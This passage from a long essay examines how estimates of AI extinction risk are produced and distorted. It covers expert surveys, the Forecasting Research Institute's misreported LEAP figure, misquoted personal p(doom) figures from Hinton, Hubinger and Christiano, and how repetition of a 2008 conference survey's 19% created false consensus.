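The same defence doesn't work for the 2022 survey, which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. If everyone who dropped out would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share giving at least 10% on the loss-of-control question from a half to about 36%. This is an extreme assumption, since people abandon long surveys for many reasons. But the *FAQ* describes the other surveys as very similar to the 2023 one, and the 2022 survey, the source of the famous sentence, had a different dropout rate.

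The hardest objection to settle is about the people who never took part, 85% of those contacted in 2023. Grace offers several reasons to doubt that they would change the result much:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have chosen to take part, or not to, because of the extinction questions.
- AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.
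- Only 10.3% of respondents described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5% on the extinction questions.

The last of these is good evidence that committed AI safety researchers aren't producing the result. It is weaker evidence about the opposite bias, because a researcher who recognised the survey and thought it didn't deserve an answer is missing from every subgroup, including the one that had hardly thought about the topic. AI Impacts gave non-respondents in 2024 a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands did, which is too few to settle anything. Two of them cited worries about what such research leads to.

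Some of the non-response bias that AI Impacts could measure runs in the opposite direction from the one critics suggest. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Grace accepts that some non-response bias remains and suggests paying a subset of people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

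Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the research. Grace replies that such funding is easy to get and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised answers and the full set of questions are public, so readers can check the survey themselves. The funding could still have influenced which questions the group asked.

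None of this shows that the researchers' guesses are reliable. Grace doesn't claim that they are, and the survey itself gives a reason for doubt. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Changing the noun and adding a few preliminary questions moved the forecast by 69 years, so small changes of wording could also matter when people restate the extinction questions.

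Grace argues that the answers are still worth reporting because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this to be false. That argument seems right whether or not the 5% is accurate.

### A share of the panel reported as a chance

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake with one of its own results. The result is about the speed of AI progress rather than risk, but critics and authors debated it publicly, so readers can trace the figure almost day by day.

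The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 10 November 2025), originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. The report contrasted this with the much bolder predictions of AI company leaders.

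The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts were predicting a vote, not the probability of each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), who quotes the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to an election forecast in which a candidate gets 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it certainly isn't 55%.

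The blogger titotal took up the criticism and distinguished three questions that the report had conflated. The main text read as if the institute had asked for the chance of rapid progress. A footnote described a question about the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The survey actually asked what share of the panel would choose it.

In titotal's example, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel is fallible, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really has been rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it if not. There are then two ways for the panel to end up at "rapid":

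- Progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207.
- Progress is not rapid and the panel gets it wrong: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154.

The total is 0.361, so an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36%. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer is 28%. Both answers are higher than 23% because there are many more futures without rapid progress than with it, so even a modest error rate in those futures adds a lot to the answer.

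A reader of the report has to work backwards from the expert's answer to the belief. Suppose the answer is 23% and the panel has the first set of error rates. If p is the expert's belief, then 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.23, and p is about 4%. With a 10% error rate in both directions, p is about 16%. The published 23% is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs, depending on how far the experts trusted one another's judgement, which the survey didn't ask about.

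The scoring rule also affects the best answer to the question about shares. titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were not. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. That is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (The post has 20 people and 35%, apparently from slightly different inputs.) Scoring by absolute error would reward forecasting the more likely result, 13 people, or 23%. Few people filling in a long survey will have worked this out. At least one superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, later admitted answering the simple question about the chance of rapid progress instead.

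### The correction and the defence

The institute corrected the report within about three weeks. Bouchard first complained that it had left out the words "best matching", and one of its authors promised to restore them but defended the use of probabilities. Bouchard raised the problem of vote shares on 20 November, and titotal pressed the institute about it. By 2 December the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its online announcement.

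The report also had a reasonable defence of the question. The panel's votes can be counted, but people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct forecast couldn't be scored. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the report's authors, gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If Bob is asked what his peers will say, his forecast doesn't depend on his own verdict. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored but would also ask the direct question, since a forecast of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

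Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which has other evidence behind it. titotal concedes this. But people who quote a report usually take one number from it, and this was an obvious choice. The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but it can't repair the data, because an unknown number of panelists answered a different question.

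The report's executive summary also misdescribed the low-progress figure, as a 28% chance that AI would "plateau at close-to-current levels". The slow scenario that panelists read was more advanced than that. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. It was also the least advanced of the three options, so a panelist who expected AI to stall had to choose it. "Experts see a 28% chance that AI stalls" would therefore be as poor a restatement as the one about rapid progress, and it would appeal to sceptics of AI.

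### After the correction

Some of the press coverage had used the original wording. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds experts gave the tech leaders' timeline. The report had claimed only that the rapid scenario matched some of those leaders' predictions.

The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote in December that the average expert sees "only a 23% chance" that the world will "closely mirror" the rapid scenario. This wording keeps "chance" and also drops "most" from "most closely". The survey asked panelists to pick the nearest of three descriptions, and even the nearest may not be close.

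The old wording even survived on the page that the institute had corrected. An automatic summary beneath its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum went on telling readers that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance, while the announcement itself now described a share of the panel. (Machine summaries cause this kind of trouble more generally.)

Some of the same confusion remains in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the institute's researchers (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which used the same three scenarios with a different sample. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The introduction presents these figures as each respondent's own probability that the world will end up in a given scenario, but according to the results section, respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would pick. Comparing the economists'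 14% with LEAP's 23% can't show that better wording explains the difference, because the samples differ.

A LEAP survey from the spring of 2026 asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert answered 80%. The panelists then gave a year, assuming this happens, and the median was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents these results under a heading stating that most experts expect AGI this century, with 2050 as the median date. The heading omits both the panel's agreement and the assumption behind the date. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and that chance wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

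## Personal estimates by well-known people

A famous person's estimate often begins as a few words in a conversation, whereas survey organisers usually publish their questions. On BBC radio in December 2024, an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, whether he had changed his mind about a 1 in 10 chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered. The Guardian reported that Hinton had shortened the odds of human extinction within thirty years, but it put only the range in quotation marks and gave the outcome and time frame in the reporter's words.

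Others then treated the range as an established fact about Hinton, and reporters could use it without asking him. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) used the range, including its thirty-year time frame, to introduce the answers of five experts, three of whom said no. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

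### Four figures side by side

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

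Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set this beside figures from Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years. These are the statements behind the four figures:

| Speaker | Date | Words | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | "10% to 20%" | Human extinction, as reported | 30 years, as reported | None stated |
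| Musk | March 2024 | "about 10% or 20% or something like that" | AI will "end humanity" | None | None stated |
| Amodei | September 2025 | "a 25% chance" | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated |

Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are the easiest to compare because both are for extinction and both have a horizon. Neither has said that the risk is the same in every decade. If it were, more than 10% in ten years would mean more than 27% in thirty, which is above Hinton's range. But if most of the risk falls in the next ten years, Hubinger could put the thirty-year risk at 15%, which is within Hinton's range. Hubinger's ">10%" is also only a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%.

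Musk's estimate comes partly from Hinton. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives the full remark, in which Musk says "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" just before giving the numbers. Axios left out the mention of Hinton and reported that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%".

Amodei's 25% can't be ranked against the others, because things could go "really, really badly" without humans going extinct. His probability of extinction could be well below Hubinger's. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he had given a range of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether because people misused AI or because AI systems themselves went wrong. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the same week as the other Axios article, quotes the range instead of the 25%, so readers of both might wonder whether he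 had changed his mind.

### What happened to Hubinger's figure in two days

Hubinger's post was short, public and specific, but writers still changed its claim almost at once. On 9 September, the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger hadn't stated.

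Coxon's post gave no probability. He wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon. The key points directly below the headline report the two men's statements separately and correctly.

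Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* makes the opposite mistake. It describes Coxon as warning of the end of humanity "within the next decade" and then quotes him on "the end of the decade". The article does include a follow-up post by Hubinger that most of the coverage needed, because a reader who knows only his first post could easily think he meant the chatbots already on sale. In the follow-up, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

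### Hinton's other numbers

Hinton has given several figures, which don't form a simple trend. In spring 2024, TechRadar reported his estimate as 10% within twenty years. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, he said his own impression was above 50%, but that he put the figure at 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. The range attributed to him therefore reflects the opinions of people who worry less than he does. Musk had attributed the same range to him three months earlier, which suggests that Hinton had used it before the METR session.

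Hinton has also kept talking about the subject without updating his estimate. In November 2026, after hearing lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he said that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that hearing Christiano say eighteen months was "terrifying". Freedom Bunker reports this and, further down, repeats the 10% to 20% estimate without a date. Hinton might still give that range, but a shorter timeline is a good reason to ask him again. He has been open to a higher near-term risk. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider, says he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

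### How the public lists work

Lists of p(doom) figures go back at least to March 2023, when the blogger Scott Alexander included one in a post that SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio. Alexander listed Christiano at 10% to 20% and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky at 50%, noting that Karnofsky's figure was for "a somewhat related question".

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, keeps one of the best-known lists, the *List of p(doom) values*. It warns readers that people define doom differently and often give no time frame, but it ranks everyone in a single column, along with survey averages and other dangers such as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Placing Amodei's guess next to a known chance of 1 in 6 makes his guess look more precise than it is.

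The entries in the May 2026 copy of PauseAI's list have no dates, and revisions can remove information. In an earlier version, PauseAI described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next thirty years if AI is unregulated. In the later note, it wrote only that he had recently called good outcomes "Kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10%. PauseAI was right to include the newer remark, but it removed the outcome, time horizon and condition of the older estimate.

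Wikipedia's article on p(doom) does better on dates, since 30 of its 39 entries had one in November 2026. Some of them are misleading, though:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has an estimate dated May 2025. The source is an online interview from May 2011, and the 2025 date is when a Wikipedia editor looked at it.
- Ord's 10% has the date of a news article from October 2023, although he published it in 2020.
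- Amodei's entry reads 10–25% and is dated September 2025. The article it cites has the 25% in its headline, and an older copy of the list already contained the range, so an editor probably attached a new date and source to an old figure.

A reader who wanted to know whether opinions had shifted since ChatGPT came out would count Legg's answer from 2011 among the recent ones.

Converting words into numbers can also mislead readers. Karnofsky's entry is 10–90%, from a 2022 post about what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. In it he says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, so the range describes which opinions he finds reasonable, not the uncertainty in his own estimate. The entry for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is ">0%", with the explanation "Big enough to take seriously", which is more informative than the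 number.

The choice of people is loose too. Wikipedia's list includes Turing Award winners, journalists and a live streamer, who have in common that they each said something an editor could turn into a figure. The lists also prompt people to give new estimates. In March 2024 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, posted "I am at 99.999999%" with a link to PauseAI's list. He was missing from the earlier version of that list and is at the top of the later one. Wikipedia gives him a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%, which is wide in terms of survival, from 1 chance in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million.

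AI Impacts keeps a table that is more useful than a list with one number per person. It gives each estimate's year, exact outcome and source, and the time horizon where there is one. It also includes both of Ord's 2020 estimates, which are 10% by 2120 and 20% if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century.

### Yann LeCun's "less than 0.01%"

The lowest well-known estimate is from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. Wikipedia gives it as <0.01%, citing a TechRadar article. That article attributes the same figure to LeCun, adding "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but doesn't quote him or say where he gave the estimate. It ends by referring readers to a list of p(doom) values.

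PauseAI and TechRadar both make the same asteroid comparison for LeCun and call him one of the three godfathers of AI. TechRadar therefore probably took the figure from PauseAI's list. If so, Wikipedia is citing a news article that copied the figure from another list.

The 0.01% figure doesn't follow from the comparison "less likely than an asteroid". If Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for asteroids is right, a risk below that would be at least a hundred times smaller than 0.01% (1 in 10,000). Axios quotes a different comparison from LeCun, who says that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who thought a nuclear holocaust had a 5% chance could say the same about a 0.5% risk from AI.

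LeCun clearly thinks the danger is very small, but the percentage attributed to him is doubtful. In *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a commenter points out that a tweet linked as evidence of LeCun's view doesn't contain the claim, and asks whether he has ever said the risk is even below 0.1%. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* lists his extinction estimate as "effectively zero", on the evidence that he called such fears "complete B.S." That remark doesn't state a probability, and sceptics' words shouldn't be turned into estimates any more than other people's should.

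### Paul Christiano's many numbers

Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. In April 2023 he published a breakdown of his views because he had given a few numbers on a podcast and people had misinterpreted them. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the parts:

- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems go on to build.
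- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. This includes the 22% and the 9%, and the remaining 15% is for other ways of going wrong.

A journalist could accurately quote Christiano's post as giving a probability of 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Within a week of the post, The Independent ran a headline about a 50% chance of "doom". Wikipedia's list gives the 50% figure and dates it to the newspaper article. Its footnote adds detail but changes "most humans die" to "human extinction", although Christiano had explained in the comments on his post that "most" meant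 more than half.

Christiano gave new estimates when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a discussion of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and were not based on a model.

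A warning from Christiano made headlines in November. The transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) begins with him saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He declined to put a number on that risk, since there is no model or set of similar past events to take one from. But he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", and that he hoped the real probability was much lower.

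In the introduction before the lecture, the host Rob Wiblin first says that the risk may be as high as 50% without significant extra precautions, which is a looser condition than Christiano's. A little later he talks of driving the risk "down from 50%", without stating any condition.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes Christiano as seeing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on the website Futurism, says he put the chance of AI misalignment making normal life impossible within a year at perhaps 20%. That outcome is broader than a takeover because it includes collateral damage.

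No single entry for Christiano in a list would represent his views well. Replacing 50% with 15% would make him look less worried, although the new figure covers only three years and he had become much more alarmed about the near future. Keeping 50% would hide that change, and any percentage for "high risk" would be invented. The coin flip looks like an update of the old 50%, but in 2023 he had also guessed about 50% for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. Even "more like a 10% risk" may not be a revision, because 4% is closer in ratio to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4).

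The better solution is to keep each statement and add new ones underneath:

| Date | Christiano's estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None | Realistic efforts to prevent it |
| April 2023 | 46% | Future irreversibly messed up | 10 years after powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it |
| September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | All things considered |
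| November 2026 | "high risk", no number | AI takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses |
| November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None | AI built as fast as possible |

This is longer than "50%", but it shows that his horizon became much shorter, which is the main change, and it leaves open whether his total probability of a takeover went up.

### The case for and against quoting them

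The best reason to quote these figures is that they show what people whose opinions matter believe. Axios compares Hubinger's post to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would want to know that, however rough the estimate. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and Coxon as saying that executives speak more mildly in public than in private. If Coxon is right, a plain number from someone senior is unusually informative. It is also more precise than the word "could", which fits a one in a billion chance as well as a 50% one.

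Hinton, who has given such probabilities himself, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Huang has made a similar complaint, though he had his own reasons to, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on. Hinton's Nobel Prize for neural networks shows that he understands the technology, but it's much weaker evidence that he can forecast something that has never happened. A headline with his name and a percentage in it can lead readers to mistake his technical expertise for forecasting ability.

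Some people also suspect the motives behind the figures. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. That's hard to rule out, but marketing is an unlikely motive for Hubinger's post, since he also wrote that his company had no plan for making superintelligence safe. It can't explain Hinton's figure, which is years older.

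People willing to give a number are also more likely to appear in lists and headlines. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3. He gave no percentage there, and he is not on Wikipedia's list.

In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter suggests asking people which policies they support instead of how likely they think catastrophe is, because people who argue endlessly about beliefs can sometimes agree quickly on what to do. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) similarly argue that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Focusing on policy works for measures that are worth taking at almost any level of risk, but less well for those that require large sacrifices, such as a ban on superintelligence. Someone who puts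 the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million will probably disagree about a ban because of those estimates.

The figures seem worth quoting as evidence of what someone believes, but a poor basis for saying how big the risk is. Much of the damage comes from quoting them without the speaker's caveats. In 2023 Christiano wrote that he wouldn't recommend deferring to his 15%, the only one of his numbers related to his day job, and definitely not to the rest.

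## How repetition passes for independent evidence

Before Toby Ord published his estimate of 1 in 6, several writers who wanted a figure for total risk used 19%, the supposed chance that humans will be extinct by 2100. The figure comes from one questionnaire, but it appears in journal articles, a magazine, a database and Wikipedia, so it seems well supported to anyone who looks it up.

### The conference survey of 2008

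*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a five-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It summarises answers to a questionnaire circulated at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008.

Participants gave their best guesses at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion people or cause human extinction before 2100. Their median estimate of the overall risk of extinction was 19%. The highest median extinction estimates for single hazards were 5% each, for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. The median for nuclear war was 1%.

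The summary doesn't give the number of respondents. A reader could only estimate it by counting the grey dots in the appendix, which stand for individual answers. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than other experts in their fields. Bostrom later described them as mainly academic experts and warned that they didn't necessarily represent the wider expert community.

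Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the results "should be taken with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero, and counting those blanks as zeros could only have lowered the medians. They also expected several biases, including the availability heuristic (judging an event likelier because examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a higher total after first considering a risk in parts). The 19% is especially open to unpacking bias if respondents reached the overall question after working through eight separate disasters, as the order of the results suggests.

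Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference may already have compared views, so the organisers can't assume that the answers are independent. Some of the agreement behind the 19% may therefore have come from participants repeating one another, even before the figure spread beyond Oxford.

### Four sources and one estimate

Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* credits the 19% to "a 2008 survey of experts" and leaves out the warning. The article places the figure between the 9.5% derived from the Stern Review and Martin Rees's 50-50 odds, and argues that 9.5% is low by comparison. Only the conference survey estimated the chance of extinction, since Stern's figure was a modelling assumption and Rees was talking about civilisation. Readers of the article, however, see three authorities who all think the danger is great.

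In July 2018, Boeree (2018) quoted the figure without naming any source in *Why haven't we found aliens yet?*, a Vox article about a paper on extraterrestrial life. Boeree wrote that estimates from "various specialists in existential risk" put the chance of extinction by the end of the century at 5 to 19 percent. The 19 percent is the survey's median. The 5 percent has no obvious source, but it matches the survey's medians for AI and for nanotechnology weapons. If it came from there, both ends of the range come from the same questionnaire, and the lower end covers only a single hazard. The NewsTalkers, a discussion site, reposted the whole article, so a search for the range will turn up at least two pages.

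Later in 2018 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, asked for help with the same number. The member had been telling people that the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 10%, or 5–19%, and listed four sources:

- the 2008 survey;
- the Stern Review;
- Boeree's article;
- the 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.

Boeree's 19% came from the survey, the 2016 report cited both the survey and Stern, and Stern's figure was an assumption, which leaves the survey as the only estimate. The member already partly knew this, and admitted having nothing stronger than an informal conference survey to support the 10%. Few people check the numbers they quote this honestly, but the member had still been repeating the range in conversation.

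Scholarly sources have made the 19% look more reliable than it is. The University of Oxford's archive record for the *Global catastrophic risks survey* lists its peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that outside experts vetted the results. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography prints the survey's abstract under the title of the 2016 report, so anyone relying on that entry would think the report contained its own survey. An adapted copy of Aird's database has a "subjective quality weighting" column that gives the conference survey a 10, a forecasting site a 3 and Ord a 1. The survey may have earned its 10 because it had many respondents, but the summary doesn't give the number.

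The 2025 review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that Ord's overall estimate is similar to the survey's and cautions that both are subjective. The similarity is weak evidence for either number, though, because Ord also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He, Sandberg and Eric Drexler wrote the paper that Boeree reported on. Ord had very likely seen the 19% figure by the time *The Precipice* came out.

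Not everyone dropped the warning. An October 2021 copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* reprints the survey's table and tells readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". (The same copy converts John Leslie's 30% risk over five centuries into "around 9%" per century, when the right answer is 6.9%.)

### Copied references and misquoted sources

The best measurements of this kind of copying come from physics and medicine. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), the physicist Mikhail Simkin and the engineer Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints to detect copying in citations of a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Dozens of authors are very unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way, so most of them must have copied the reference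 from somebody else's list.

If each distinct misprint came from one person who typed the reference afresh, then 45 of the 196 misprinted citations, or 23%, were typed afresh. Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which authors either consult the original or copy an earlier citation, errors included, and concluded that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The misprints are good evidence that people copied references but weaker evidence that they hadn't read the papers, since an author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a colleague's bibliography.

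Shared errors are useful for tracing risk estimates. For example, BioEdge and The Irish Times both printed the same yearly and century risks, which don't match each other.

Copying also affects which evidence people hear about. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped every paper he could find on the claim that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers, linked by 675 citations. Of the citations to papers with original data, 94% went to four papers that supported the claim and 6% to six papers that weakened or contradicted it. Greenberg calls this citation bias. He also found that papers with no data of their own kept passing the claim on, which he calls amplification, and that in some cases hypotheses came to be treated as fact through citation alone.

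Greenberg counted 220,553 paths through the network that supported the claim, where a path is any chain of citations leading from one paper back to another. The 2018 forum post shows how so few citations can make so many paths. Its author could reach the survey directly, through Boeree's article or through the 2016 report, which makes three paths. Someone who then cited the post along with those three sources would have six paths to the survey, and the next person to cite everything would have twelve, all leading back to the same questionnaire.

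Papers also misreport what they cite. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies in which researchers had checked statements in medical papers against their cited sources. About 25% of the statements were inaccurate, and about 12% were seriously inaccurate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies and found that about 17% of statements were inaccurate and about 8% seriously inaccurate. The two analyses pooled different sets of studies, so the lower rates don't show that authors became more careful.

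Even at the lower rate, errors accumulate as a claim is repeated. Suppose each writer relies on the previous one without checking the original, and has an 8% chance of introducing a serious error. After three steps, 22% of the claims will contain at least one such error.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to existential risk. Physicists and medical researchers use formal citations, which leave a record, whereas extinction figures often spread through journalism, talks and conversation, where there may be no reference to check. That could make the error rate higher. But the field is also small, and a few people in it read the originals closely. Aird, for example, noticed that the appendix to the review by Beard and colleagues describes the 2008 predictions for single hazards as having no time frame. Aird suspected a mistake, and the first paragraph of the survey supports this,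 since it gives the period as "before 2100".

The way the errors arise does carry over, because copying a sentence is easier than looking up its source, whatever the subject. Citation bias probably takes a different form, since there are few original data on extinction to ignore. A campaigner can choose the higher of two guesses and a sceptic the lower, and each can find earlier writers who made the same choice.

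### Why a repeated number is convincing

Economists use the term "information cascade" for a situation in which people sensibly copy those before them, but the group as a whole learns almost nothing. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in a 1992 paper on fads and fashions.

Suppose people take turns saying whether some risk is high or low. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. The first person's clue points to "high", so she says "high". The second person's clue also points to "high", so he agrees. The third person's clue points to "low", but two clues outweigh one, so she says "high" as well. The fourth person learns nothing from her answer, because she would have said "high" whatever her clue was. He therefore also says "high" whatever his clue is, and so does everyone after him.

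The cascade starts as soon as two people in a row agree after the evidence was tied. If people follow their own clue when the evidence is tied, those two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise the evidence is tied again and the process repeats with the next two people. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, even if a hundred people take part. If the same hundred people had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

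Anderson and Holt tested information cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), using coloured balls as clues and paying participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them. A complete cascade is less likely with risk estimates, because someone who can give any number reveals more than someone who must choose between two answers, as the participants did. But people tend to round to 5%, 10% or 20%, which hides small disagreements, and so does moving from 4% to 5% because others said 5%.

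Repetition also influences people who aren't reasoning about it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have seen or heard it before. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, found that an opinion seems more widely held when people hear it several times from one person, even when they know the same person is repeating it.

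The experiment closest to the history of the 19% is in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by Yousif, Aboody and Keil. Some participants read several reports that drew on different original sources, and others read several reports that all relied on the same one. The two groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that several original sources would be more believable than one. People seem to understand the principle but fail to apply it, which suggests that warning readers about repeated sources will do little good unless somebody also shows them which original source each report relies on.

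### How much ten estimates are worth

Repeating someone else's number is the extreme case of dependence between estimates. More often, people give their own estimates after reading the same books and talking to the same colleagues. In a note at the top of the database, Aird calls the estimates "unlikely to be very independent" because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Such estimates are stronger evidence than a single number repeated, but weaker than estimates made independently.

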